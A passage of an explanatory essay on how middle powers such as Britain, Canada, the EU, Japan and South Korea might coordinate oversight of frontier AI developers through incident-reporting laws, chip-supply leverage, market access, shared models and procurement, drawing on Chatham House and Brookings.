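Together, the middle powers have both the chip equipment and the market. Britain could add AISI's expertise in testing. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, urges the British government to bring such countries together. It considers the September appeal for control of frontier models promising, but only "a call to action". It also reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had called for coalitions of like-minded countries, and that Britain was considering a law to make companies report serious AI incidents.

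A coalition could start with that kind of law. If Britain, Canada and the EU required the same incident reports, a developer would find it harder to leave all three markets than to leave one. The coalition would not need American consent, nor would it need to threaten to stop selling machines.

Using chip supplies and market access together would be harder because different governments control them. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, the Commission enforces the AI Act, and Japan and South Korea control exports of their own materials and memory chips. MacAskill's proposed treaty project would give the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea founding seats, but these countries would first have to agree on what to ask for.

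Interests differ even within Europe. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, and member states compete to host data centres and promote their own companies. Brookings mentions mistrust between Japan and South Korea over technology transfer. Washington can also deal with each government separately, as it tried with the Europeans over satellites in 1964.

The United States may also ask its partners to choose between Pax Silica and conflicting initiatives. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter stating that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could cover an independent project by American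 allies. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

For now, many governments avoid choosing between oversight of AI models and security of supplies. According to Chatham House, Australia, Singapore and the UAE backed the September appeal. They signed the San Francisco Declaration two months later. The two texts are compatible because the appeal concerns oversight and the declaration concerns supplies. But if Washington objected to an international body for frontier AI, these countries would have to decide which mattered more to them.

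Ahmad's review of a book on technology cooperation between middle powers reports that these countries signed more agreements in the first half of 2025 than in all of 2024. He doubts that such agreements escape American influence, because many of the countries depend closely on the United States. The increase shows that governments want alternatives, but a partnership on digital trade or health does not help them change a developer's decision.

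Chip suppliers and the European Union could also build their own models. The University of Oxford describes a proposal, to which Ben Harack contributed, for mid-sized economies to pursue frontier AI together, since none of them could compete alone with the United States or China. A good shared model would make a threat to exclude an American model more believable, because European hospitals and banks would have an alternative.

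Brookings recommends that middle powers pursue a narrower aim and concentrate on AI for factories, transport and critical infrastructure, where their industrial data and engineering are valuable. Under its proposal, countries would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate or block the project. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a company, capital and firm orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the large American providers.

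Money is a serious obstacle. The EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for new AI computing centres, while five American companies expected to spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Brookings suggests using government purchases instead, since EU public bodies already spend about €2 trillion a year. Even a small share of that would give a European or Japanese supplier guaranteed customers.

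But new projects would still need American chips. Noetra, a Japanese venture building models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which the United States could restrict. A coalition could keep spare chips and support Asian manufacturers, but Brookings does not expect this to close the gap in computing power.

An earlier study, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), is more pessimistic about cooperation. It describes international coordination as close to impossible under present conditions and advises governments to prepare for the aftermath of an AI crisis, when the United States and China might be more willing to act. A coalition that had already agreed on incident reports, tests and a list of demands could then move quickly. Without that preparation, its members would probably turn to Washington one by one, as Britain did in September.
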